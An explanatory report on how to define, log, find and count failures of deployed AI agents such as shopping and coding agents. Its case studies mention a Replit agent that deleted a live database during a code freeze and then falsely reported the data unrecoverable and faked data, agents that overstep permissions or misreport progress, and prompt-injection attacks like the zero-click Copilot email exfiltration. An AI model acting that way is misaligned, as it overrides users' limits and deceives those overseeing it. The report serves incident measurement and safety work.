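# Incident reporting and failure-rate measurement for deployed AI agents

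## What counting an AI agent's failures involves

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions for a user. Agents sometimes order the wrong item, email the wrong person or delete a file the user wanted to keep. A failure rate is the number of such failures divided by the amount of work the agents did. It lets people compare one agent with another, or this year with last. Nearly all the difficulty in calculating it lies in deciding what counts as a failure, finding the failures, and choosing how to measure the work.

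### Agents that act for ordinary users

Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta released one called Muse in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that two weeks after the launch, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT.

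OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, the same month. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Dot that checks apartment listings against a budget and a list of must-haves, and reports any matches. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Amazon's shopping agent has a narrower range of tasks. It fills carts, buys essentials and tracks prices, and it reached Canada in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026).

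An AI agent can act without waiting for the user, so its mistake may have cost money before anyone checks. If a chatbot that only answers questions recommends the wrong television, the user can ignore the advice, whereas an agent may already have bought the television. Some of an agent's actions are also irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Makers therefore add an approval step before the agent acts. Dots users approve every purchase, and Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. The protection depends on whether people read what they approve. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also cites Summer Yue, a Meta employee who wrote that an agent running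 on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

### The basic terms

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to order a dairy-free birthday cake for a child with a milk allergy, and the agent picks an ordinary cake. This is a *failure*, which means that the agent's conduct or result departs from what the user asked for or allowed, whether or not it causes harm. Other terms may also apply, depending on what happens next.

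If the user notices the mistake on the approval screen and rejects the order, the event is a *hazard*, meaning it could plausibly have led to an incident but did not. A hazard that came this close is a near miss. If instead the cake arrives and the child eats it and falls ill, the event is an *incident*, in which an AI system's use or malfunction directly or indirectly caused harm. The illness is *realised harm* because a real party suffered it. A researcher who builds a fake bakery website and shows that it can trick the agent into ordering forty cakes has shown only that harm is possible.

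Some failures are not even hazards. An agent that orders the right dairy-free cake with blue icing instead of green has failed, but it is hard to see how this could harm anyone. An incident can also happen without a failure, as when a user tells an agent to send a neighbour a threatening message and the agent does so. Counts of failures and incidents therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

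These meanings of incident and hazard follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates policy among its members. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that qualify: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, instead counts "an alleged harm or near harm event" (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). The cake that the user refused is a hazard under the OECD's definition and could be an incident under the database's.

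Aviation has yet another definition of "incident." *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, explains that in aviation an *accident* involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an *incident* only raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. Anyone who reads that an industry had 300 incidents last year needs to know which definition was used to count them.

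The remaining terms belong to the division. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. For a shopping agent the obvious measure is the number of orders it placed, though other units are possible and give different results. The *failure rate* is then

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

with the failures as the numerator and the exposure as the denominator. If the agent got 6 orders wrong in March and placed 2,000 orders that month, its failure rate was 3 per 1,000 orders.

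The numerator and denominator of a failure rate have to cover the same period and the same population. In early December 2026, Dots were available in most of the world, but Keverenge describes checkout as a feature for subscribers in the United States. Dividing wrong purchases by all Dots users worldwide would make the rate too low, because many of those users had a Dot that could not have bought anything.

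### Why a count is not enough

An agent's failure count can rise while its failure rate falls. If a shopping agent had 20 recorded failures in 10,000 orders last year and 50 in 100,000 orders this year, its count more than doubled, but its failure rate fell from 2 per 1,000 orders to 0.5 per 1,000.

The count still matters for some purposes. Fifty customers had a bad experience instead of twenty, and whoever handles the refunds has more work. But the count can't show whether the agent has become more reliable. Air travel is the standard example of measuring improvement with a rate. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The raw number of deaths would show a far smaller improvement because people now fly much more.

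A count of failures can rise because of more use, worse behaviour, more reporting or a wider definition of failure. The first three come from *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026), which considers what it could mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, reporting or detection might have improved, or deployment might have doubled. Reporting here includes detection, since both raise the share of failures that somebody records.

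Several of the factors that determine a failure count can change at once, and for Dots they may have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that in December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. A month earlier, the company had begun sending some Dots tasks to models that use less computing power than its top model. Extending Dots to the lower-priced plan means more use, while the change in models could raise or lower the failure rate, and nothing OpenAI told reporters settles which. Some retailers, including Amazon, also block other companies' shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). If a maker started counting blocked orders as failures, its count would rise suddenly with no change in the agent.

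It helps to write the count as a product:

recorded failures = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures recorded

The second factor depends on how failure is defined, since a wider definition counts more events as failures. The table shows a hypothetical agent with 20 recorded failures and several changes, each of which on its own doubles the count to 40.

| What changed | Orders | Failures per 1,000 orders | Share recorded | Failures recorded | Recorded per 1,000 orders |
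|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10,000 | 4 | half | 20 | 2 |
| Use doubled | 20,000 | 4 | half | 40 | 2 |
| The agent failed twice as often | 10,000 | 8 | half | 40 | 4 |
| Users reported every failure | 10,000 | 4 | all | 40 | 4 |
| The maker began counting wrong items that users caught before paying | 10,000 | 8 | half | 40 | 4 |

Dividing by orders distinguishes growth in use from the other explanations, because the recorded rate stays at 2 in that case. The last three rows remain identical. Santoro is right that nobody can tell the explanations apart without a denominator, but a denominator only isolates one of them. To separate the other three, the maker also has to keep the definition of a failure fixed and have some idea of what share of failures gets recorded.

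The same caution applies to the agent that went from 20 failures to 50. Its improvement is real only if the definition of a failure and the share of failures recorded stayed the same. Suppose it still failed 4 times in every 1,000 orders, as in the table's starting row. It would have failed 400 times in 100,000 orders. If users had grown tired of complaining and recorded only one failure in eight, the count would still be 50.

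Incomplete recording is a particular problem for public databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that these databases rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Databases also typically file an incident under the date of the report, which can come days or months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The most recent months therefore appear to have fewer incidents than they did until the late reports arrive. To correct for this, the paper borrows a method from epidemiology that estimates how long reports usually take and adjusts the recent counts accordingly.

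In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports of them, because several articles often describe the same event. Counting each report as an incident would overstate the total more than fourfold.

### Who needs a rate

The maker of an agent mostly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, and on which tasks. It can find out by logging both the failures and the orders, and by testing the agent before release. OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation, as Forlini describes it, covers tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. In a test of this kind, the denominator of the failure rate is known because the tester sets every task. But real users ask for stranger things than the tester does and have messier accounts, so a test score can't stand in for the failure rate in use.

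A regulator wants to know how companies compare and whether the public is suffering more harm than before. It will usually care more about incidents than about trivial failures, and it needs every company to use the same definition. Santoro notes that regulators can make these comparisons for driverless cars, because mandatory reports and vehicle data let them calculate crashes per million miles for different companies, places and periods. He argues that in nearly every other use of AI, the denominator, equivalent to miles driven, is hard to determine.

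Insurers use the failure rate to set prices. At 0.5 failures per 1,000 orders and an average loss of $40, failures cost 2 cents per order. A failure that happens once in a million orders and costs $100,000 would add 10 cents per order, five times as much as the ordinary failures combined, but would barely change the overall failure rate. Insurers therefore need rates broken down by size of loss. Some are already wary. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI-related claims.

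Users want to know what they can safely leave to an agent. Someone who places 100 orders a year through an agent that fails 0.5 times per 1,000 orders can expect about one wrong order in twenty years. At 2 failures per 1,000, they can expect about one in five years. Either rate might be fine for groceries. Neither helps much with a cake for an allergic child, because the average across all users' orders may not be close to the rate for that kind of order. The user also has to weigh how bad a mistake would be.

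### The order of work

Measuring a failure rate takes eight steps. The order matters because mistakes in earlier steps carry into later ones. For example, if the definition of a failure changes partway through, someone has to count again.

1. Define what counts as a failure, in writing and before looking at the data, so that two people who read the same log reach the same answer.
2. Record what the agent did. Muse shows its user an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, and without something of this kind many failures leave no trace.
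3. Gather the failures that the logs miss, from users and from public databases, and merge several reports of one event.
4. Report to the authorities whatever the law requires. Legal deadlines do not wait for the statistics, so in practice this runs alongside the other steps.
5. Choose the exposure, so that the denominator includes only activity in which the failure could have happened.
6. Calculate the rate and its uncertainty. Five failures in 10,000 orders and 500 in a million give the same rate, but the second figure is much firmer.
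7. Compare the result with an earlier version, another agent or a person doing the same task. Both sides need the same definition and the same unit, a condition that also applies to comparisons with older records such as California's disengagement reports for driverless cars.
8. Publish the rate together with the definition, the period, both halves of the division and the known gaps, so that a sceptical reader can redo the sum.

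## Deciding what counts as a failure

A counting rule is the written test for which events go into the numerator of the failure rate. Two careful people could apply the rule "any order the user did not want" to the same log and reach very different totals, because it leaves unclear whether to count an order that the user cancelled in time, one that a scam website tricked the agent into placing, or one that the agent recommended and the user placed.

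The most developed rules come from organisations that track harm from all kinds of AI, so they fit agents imperfectly. They are still the best place to start, because the organisations' editors have had to decide many difficult cases.

### Harm, near misses and demonstrations

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both define incidents in terms of harm, but only the database counts near harm as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that has started moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot's built-in safeguard detects the abnormal movement and shuts it down.

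This distinction is hard to apply to consumer agents, because users often catch their mistakes at the approval screen. The screen looks like a safeguard because the maker built it, but the person who read it and refused the ordinary cake is not part of the software. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can also include its human operators, so the refused cake could be classified either way. A maker who treats each refusal as a working safeguard will report far fewer failures than one who counts every wrong order the agent proposed. Counting every wrong order measures the agent better, because the agent made the mistake regardless of who caught it.

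Some reports describe no event, only a weakness that could cause one. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate category, the *issue*, for harms that have not happened yet or that nobody has detected. The AI Incident Database had by then received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but none identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else. Without a second category, the reports could not be added until someone documented such a mistake. McGregor, Paeth and Lam modeled the change on a public list of software vulnerabilities, which records a weakness separately from any break-in that exploits it.

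The OECD's definitions have no equivalent of an "issue". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies weaknesses in a system's design, training or operating context as hazards, along with near misses.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The system's mistake harmed someone | Incident | Incident |
| Someone outside the system stopped the harm just in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
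| A built-in safeguard stopped the harm | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Researchers showed that the harm could happen | Issue | Hazard |

Neither organisation gives a figure for the smallest harm that counts. Perset and Aranda include financial loss under harm to property, so their definition, read literally, counts a user's loss of $12 on the wrong groceries as an incident. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary inconvenience but count an unjustified account suspension. A maker who borrows either definition will have to add a threshold.

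The database also records allegations, which its editors do not investigate independently. A maker with full logs can demand more evidence before counting a failure, but its count and the database's will then differ for a reason unrelated to the agent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the type of incident and how far the risk has materialised as two of seven separate choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make.

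### Who acted, and whether anyone attacked

A child who can't eat dairy could fall ill because an assistant recommended an ordinary cake as dairy-free and a parent bought it, or because an agent ordered the cake itself. Both events would qualify for the AI Incident Database, because the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly," also covers both. But only the second event belongs in a failure rate per order placed, because in the first the assistant didn't place the order.

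*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assigns one of four causal roles to every event in its catalogue of public reports about AI agents: the agent acted, a person acted on its output, the AI was the target, or someone only elicited a response from it. Harm occurred in 31 of the 36 events in which a person acted on the output, and in 124 of the 380 in which the agent acted. This difference doesn't mean that advice is more dangerous than action, because bad advice probably reaches the public record mainly when someone has followed it and been harmed, while security researchers report dangerous agent actions before anyone gets hurt.

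In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a product page, and the agent follows them. A maker should count failures from attacks, since the user still gets the wrong result. But it should report them separately from ordinary mistakes, because their number depends partly on how many attackers are trying. If scammers discover a shopping agent in May, its failure rate may double in June even though the agent hasn't changed.

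A definition of failure that covers only attacks would leave out many harmful mistakes. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 describe failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those caused harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these 92 with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involves an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass all of them and still delete a user's files by mistake.

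### One event, many records

Suppose a bug makes a shopping agent order shoes one size too small for 400 users. The maker's log records 400 failures. The AI Incident Database might record one incident and any number of *variants*, which are separate events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because editors could not write up every repeat of the same mistake by hand. They proposed numbering each variant under the original incident, so that 50.3 would mean variant 3 of incident 50.

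A failure rate per order should have 400 as its numerator, because each of those orders is in the denominator and could have gone right. Using the database's single incident instead would make the rate 400 times too low.

Public catalogues have good reasons to count differently, but this makes their totals hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues give a whole attack campaign one record, however many people it affected. Atherton and McGregor allow separate records for a campaign and for one event within it if both are useful to someone searching, so adding up incidents can count the same harm twice. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that a single entry can also contain hundreds of cases.

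The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate event. A story that newspapers return to a month later may therefore count twice. Language models also decide whether each event is an incident or a hazard, and when they label articles about the same event differently, the monitor uses the most common label.

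### How bad it was

The OECD's scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A *serious incident* involves death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a serious violation of rights. A *disaster* disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, and legal definitions vary (see the section on reporting to authorities).

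*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) makes severity one of seven mandatory fields in a 29-field report. The size of the loss and the system's level of autonomy are optional.

This scale is too coarse for a shopping agent. Nearly everything that goes wrong with an order would be a hazard or an incident, and a $12 mistake could get the same level as a $900 one. A maker could instead sort failures by outcome: no loss because the user caught the mistake before paying, a full refund, a small loss, a large loss, or harm to someone's health. Kumar and colleagues tried to record reversibility and bands of financial loss, but too few public sources included this information. The maker can record both because it knows the price of each order and whether it issued a refund.

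### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry shows how changing the counting rule affects a statistic even when the events stay the same. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles to find duplicates, and a curator reviewed each proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

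Each record needed a source the team could retrieve and a quotation from it that established the event. The team left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they lacked this support. A second person then checked all 487 records, but could see the labels already assigned. The check could therefore catch errors, but it couldn't test whether the counting rule would lead two people working separately to choose the same labels.

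The main fields are as follows.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether a real party suffered a consequence (*realised*) or someone only showed that it was possible (*demonstrated*) |
| Disclosure class | An attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a vulnerability that someone reported responsibly, or a research demonstration |
| Causal role | The agent acted, a person acted on its output, the AI was the target, or someone only elicited a response |
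| Autonomy | Assistant, approval-gated, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, judged by what the system did in the event and not by its advertising |
| AI type | Generative AI, another autonomous system such as a robot, or not AI |
| Attack surface | Which of 12 kinds of system was involved, such as a browser agent or a coding agent |
| Trigger | Which of eight routes led to the event, such as prompt injection or the agent's own action with no attacker |
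| Guardrail | Which safeguards the source mentions, if any |

What share of agent incidents cause real harm? The registry gives four answers.

| Records admitted | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, and the agent acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Generative AI, whoever acted | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| The agent acted, any type of system | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Everything | 487 | 184 | 38% |

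Adding 44 records of physical systems that do not use generative AI raises the figure from 24% to 33%, because all but one of them involved realised harm. Both figures describe the catalogue correctly, but someone studying autonomous machines in general should include these records, while someone interested in shopping agents should leave them out.

The type of disclosure has an even larger effect on the share of records with realised harm. Harm was realised in 179 of the 202 events in the wild or safety failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. The overall share therefore depends mostly on the mix of records from security researchers and records of things going wrong in use. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the first row, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the row's share from 24% to 31%,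 and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem explains most of the apparent link between autonomy and harm in the registry. Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Splitting the records by how they became public removes most of this pattern. In this table, "field events" are events in the wild and safety failures, and "reports and demonstrations" are the other two disclosure classes.

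| Autonomy | Records | Share that are field events | Harm in field events | Harm in reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field events involved harm and almost no reports or demonstrations did. The mix of these disclosure classes differs between levels. Records about assistants come overwhelmingly from researchers who found a weakness, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems describe something that happened in use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy group in the full catalogue the same mix, the shares involving harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They don't treat these as reliable estimates, because the approval-gated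 group has only a handful of field events.

More autonomy may well lead to more harm, but we can't tell from a catalogue of public reports whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to know how many tasks each kind of system carried out, and ideally they would compare systems doing the same work.

Kumar and colleagues refuse to derive a failure rate for similar reasons. They sampled what people chose to publish, and nobody publishes the millions of uneventful sessions that would make up the denominator. The numerator is also unreliable, because it grows when a company discloses its flaws conscientiously and leaves out most occasions on which a safeguard worked. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. It could profit from an alarming failure rate, so the refusal is, if anything, against its interest.

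### Two events under each rule

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then sent Lemkin a message saying that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025), and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

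A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send private data to an outsider. The user did not have to click on anything. Nobody documented harm to a customer.

| Choice | Replit deletion | Email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or near miss? | Harm | Neither, only a weakness |
| Realised or demonstrated? | Realised | Demonstrated |
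| Who acted? | The agent | The agent, since no person chose to send the data |
| Was there an attacker? | No | Yes, played by researchers |
| Registry's autonomy level | Semi-autonomous | Assistant |
| AI Incident Database's rules | Incident | Issue |
| OECD's definitions | Incident | Hazard |
| Severity on the OECD's scale | Incident, or serious incident if the loss was grave enough | Hazard, or serious hazard if the possible harm was grave enough |

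Kumar and colleagues code the email attack on Copilot as demonstrated, even though the product was real and a paper about the attack has "real-world" in its title. Their rule requires a real victim, and the attack had none. Copilot did something its user had not allowed, so the demonstration counts as a failure in a test. It belongs in a rate that divides successful attacks by attempted ones. It should not be added to a count of failures in everyday use, because it did not happen during anyone's everyday work.

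The severity assigned to the Replit deletion depends on when someone coded it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the monitor's entry for the event, refers to "permanent data loss," but Fortune reported that the data was recovered. The monitor's software writes a summary when it adds an event, so an early error can remain there after other reports correct it. Under a rule that counted only lasting losses, the deletion would be a near miss. That seems too lenient, since Lemkin lost the use of his database and had to spend time restoring it.

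The size of the event also depends on what is counted. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists one incident, five reports and four harmed parties. One of those parties is the entire group of developers who use Replit for live systems, most of whom presumably lost nothing. Counting every executive and company in the deleted data instead gives about 2,400.

Counted by failures, this one incident includes at least three: the deletion, the false message about recovery, and the fabricated test results and fake data that the database's editors mention. A maker should count one failed session when dividing by sessions, but each wrong action when dividing by individual actions.

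An editor's note in the AI Incident Database mentions a similar event in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files. That event has its own incident number and doesn't qualify as a variant of the Replit deletion, because it involved a different system.

### Failures without harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices for a particular television, and the agent buys it. The price is the lowest available and the user had planned to buy that model anyway, so they keep it and lose nothing. The OECD would have no harm to classify, and the AI Incident Database would probably treat the purchase as ordinary friction. But it is a failure under the definition used here, because the user asked for a comparison.

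Harm-based rules miss this kind of failure because they count only bad outcomes, and a good outcome may be luck. An agent that buys without permission will sooner or later buy something the user didn't want, and a maker who waits until then to count a failure has ignored the earlier warnings. The user may also mind that the agent didn't ask, even if the purchase turns out well. The section on trust discusses regret over unauthorised actions.

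Other failures are missed in the same way. An agent might open private messages that it didn't need for its task, or skip a confirmation the user had asked for and still get the right result. It might report that it cancelled a subscription when it hadn't, and the user might notice before the next payment. Users do complain about such failures, and the section on gathering failures covers a taxonomy built from their Reddit posts.

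A maker can catch these failures by asking, before considering harm, whether the user allowed each action and whether it produced what the user asked for. The television purchase fails the first test, and an approved order that arrives in the wrong size fails the second. The Replit deletion fails both, and would have even if Lemkin had restored the database within a minute.

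## Recording what the agent did and finding its failures

A maker needs a record of the request, the action and the result to judge whether the user allowed the action and whether it produced what they asked for, and needs more information to explain a failure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository because it had misinterpreted an instruction. A log that recorded only the deletion would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

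### What to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would reveal each one. They borrow this approach from aviation and other industries where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes.

*System factors* come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same whoever uses it. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer adds to every conversation) and the scaffolding (code that passes text and commands between the model, the user and the tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to the task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. These terms describe what the agent visibly does and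 don't assume that it thinks like a person.

One incident can involve all three. In a prompt injection, the planted text is a contextual factor, scaffolding that fails to filter it is a system factor, and the agent makes a cognitive error when it obeys the text. The maker could respond by improving the filter or by blocking the website where the text appeared.

To find the causes of an incident, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Much of this is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

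| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with private details removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the scaffolding, with times and anonymous user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, its settings and links to public documents | Training details, a log of changes to each version, and a secure way to run the same version again |
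| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they can do and what user data they collect | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart |

The log of changes can matter even when no single change looks wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes had together caused this, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

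Public information usually isn't enough to determine why an agent failed. Public advisories on the email attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot describe what happened but not why Copilot followed the hidden commands. Ezell and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own commands, or may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working out what to do. They would also need a record of Microsoft's fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

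Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if they are needed for an investigation. In May 2025 Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, or up to two years for violations of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. Thirty days is too short for many purchases, since someone who books a hotel in January for a March trip may not discover a mistake until check-in. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can make purchases through a user's accounts, even if nobody has reported an incident.

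### One failed booking

Suppose that in January a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon and approves the booking. In February the user's plans change, and the hotel refuses a refund. The log contains the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Two nights from Friday 12 March, refundable, at most €150 a night |
| Permissions | May use the saved card, but must ask before paying |
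| Page content read | Flexible rate: €140 a night, free cancellation. Saver rate: €118 a night, no refunds |
| Tool calls | Opened the hotel's page, selected the Saver rate, entered the guest's details, paid after approval |
| Confirmation shown | Hotel name, 12–14 March, €236 in total |
| Result | The hotel confirmed a Saver booking for €236 |
| Correction by the user | On 9 February, asked to cancel and then complained that the room should have been refundable |

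The user requested a refundable room, which rules out user error. The permissions show that the agent was allowed to pay once the user approved, so the failure was in what it bought. The page stated the terms correctly and contained no planted instructions, which rules out an attack through that page. The agent selected the Saver rate and the hotel booked that rate, so the booking tool worked, and the remaining explanation is a model error.

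The confirmation screen left out the cancellation terms, so the user approved the dates and the price with no chance to catch the mistake. If the scaffolding produces that screen, the maker also has a system factor to fix.

Changing an entry or two would change the diagnosis.

| Cause | Where to look | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Request | No mention of a refundable room |
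| Tool fault | Tool calls and result | The agent selected Flexible, but the hotel's system booked Saver |
| Attack | Page content | Hidden text telling agents to choose Saver |
| Model error | All the fields together | The original entries |

The reasoning trace may show what kind of error the model made. If the agent compares prices in the trace and never mentions refunds, it probably lost track of the condition. If it settles on Flexible just before making a tool call that selects Saver, the mistake was in carrying out the action. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

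"User error" is also a slightly unfair name for some of the cases it covers. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a 2026 study of why people step in, found that participants often didn't mention preferences, such as a toothpaste brand, until they saw the agent going against them. Such a correction gives the agent a new instruction and doesn't show that it departed from the old one, though the maker may still want the agent to ask next time.

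Real logs often don't show what caused a failure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, and used an AI model to label 16,118 episodes in which the programmer objected to something. The cause could not be inferred from the log in 27% of these episodes. The share was nearly half for faulty code and for false reports of progress, because judging these often required files or program behaviour that the conversation didn't include. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. Saving the state of the files, or of the cart for a shopping agent, before and after each action would make the cause clear in some of these cases.

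### What the logs miss

Often one company supplies the model and another builds the agent. For example, a travel company might build its booking agent on Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests from such customers into sessions. Anthropic might receive the request in which the model chose the Saver rate and, weeks later, the one containing the complaint, with nothing to connect them. It therefore analysed these customers' agents one tool call at a time. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

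A model supplier may not know whether an action was real. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests. The company that runs the tool is better placed to know. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) says that the agent's deployer and the tool's provider can both keep logs. The deployer's log is more useful for seeing how the tool affected the agent, while the provider's may reveal more about the tool's own effects. In the Lisbon case, the travel company has the user's request and the hotel has the final booking. A booking number in both logs would let someone match the two records.

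Privacy limits what staff may read. Anthropic could not manually inspect the data behind its study, so Claude classified the tool calls, and staff checked its classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A maker under similar restrictions could ask some users for permission to read their sessions, but users who agree may use the agent differently from those who refuse.

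Some failures leave no error message. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines a *silent failure* as one in which the agent leaves the task incomplete without raising an error or slowing down. A tool can also return a bad response without an error, for example by reporting that a hotel booking succeeded when it booked the wrong rate. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such cases in 15 real services. Warning the agent about a suspect response may not be enough, because agents tend to give an answer anyway. When warned agents were also told they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

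*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of records of one continuously running agent system, some of which went unnoticed for weeks. In four of the 22, the model turned error logs, old alerts or other stray text into confident false reports, including news of software releases that didn't exist. A search for error messages would not find such fluent reports. To find them, the maker has to compare the result with the request, or with an independent source such as the hotel's own record.

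### Ways of finding failures

**User feedback** is easy to collect, and the user knows what they wanted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions, distinguishes corrections, rejections, failure reports and interruptions. In one session, a user asked for a change to a text file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A maker can search its logs for all four kinds of feedback without waiting for users to press a feedback button, and can add complaints made outside the product.

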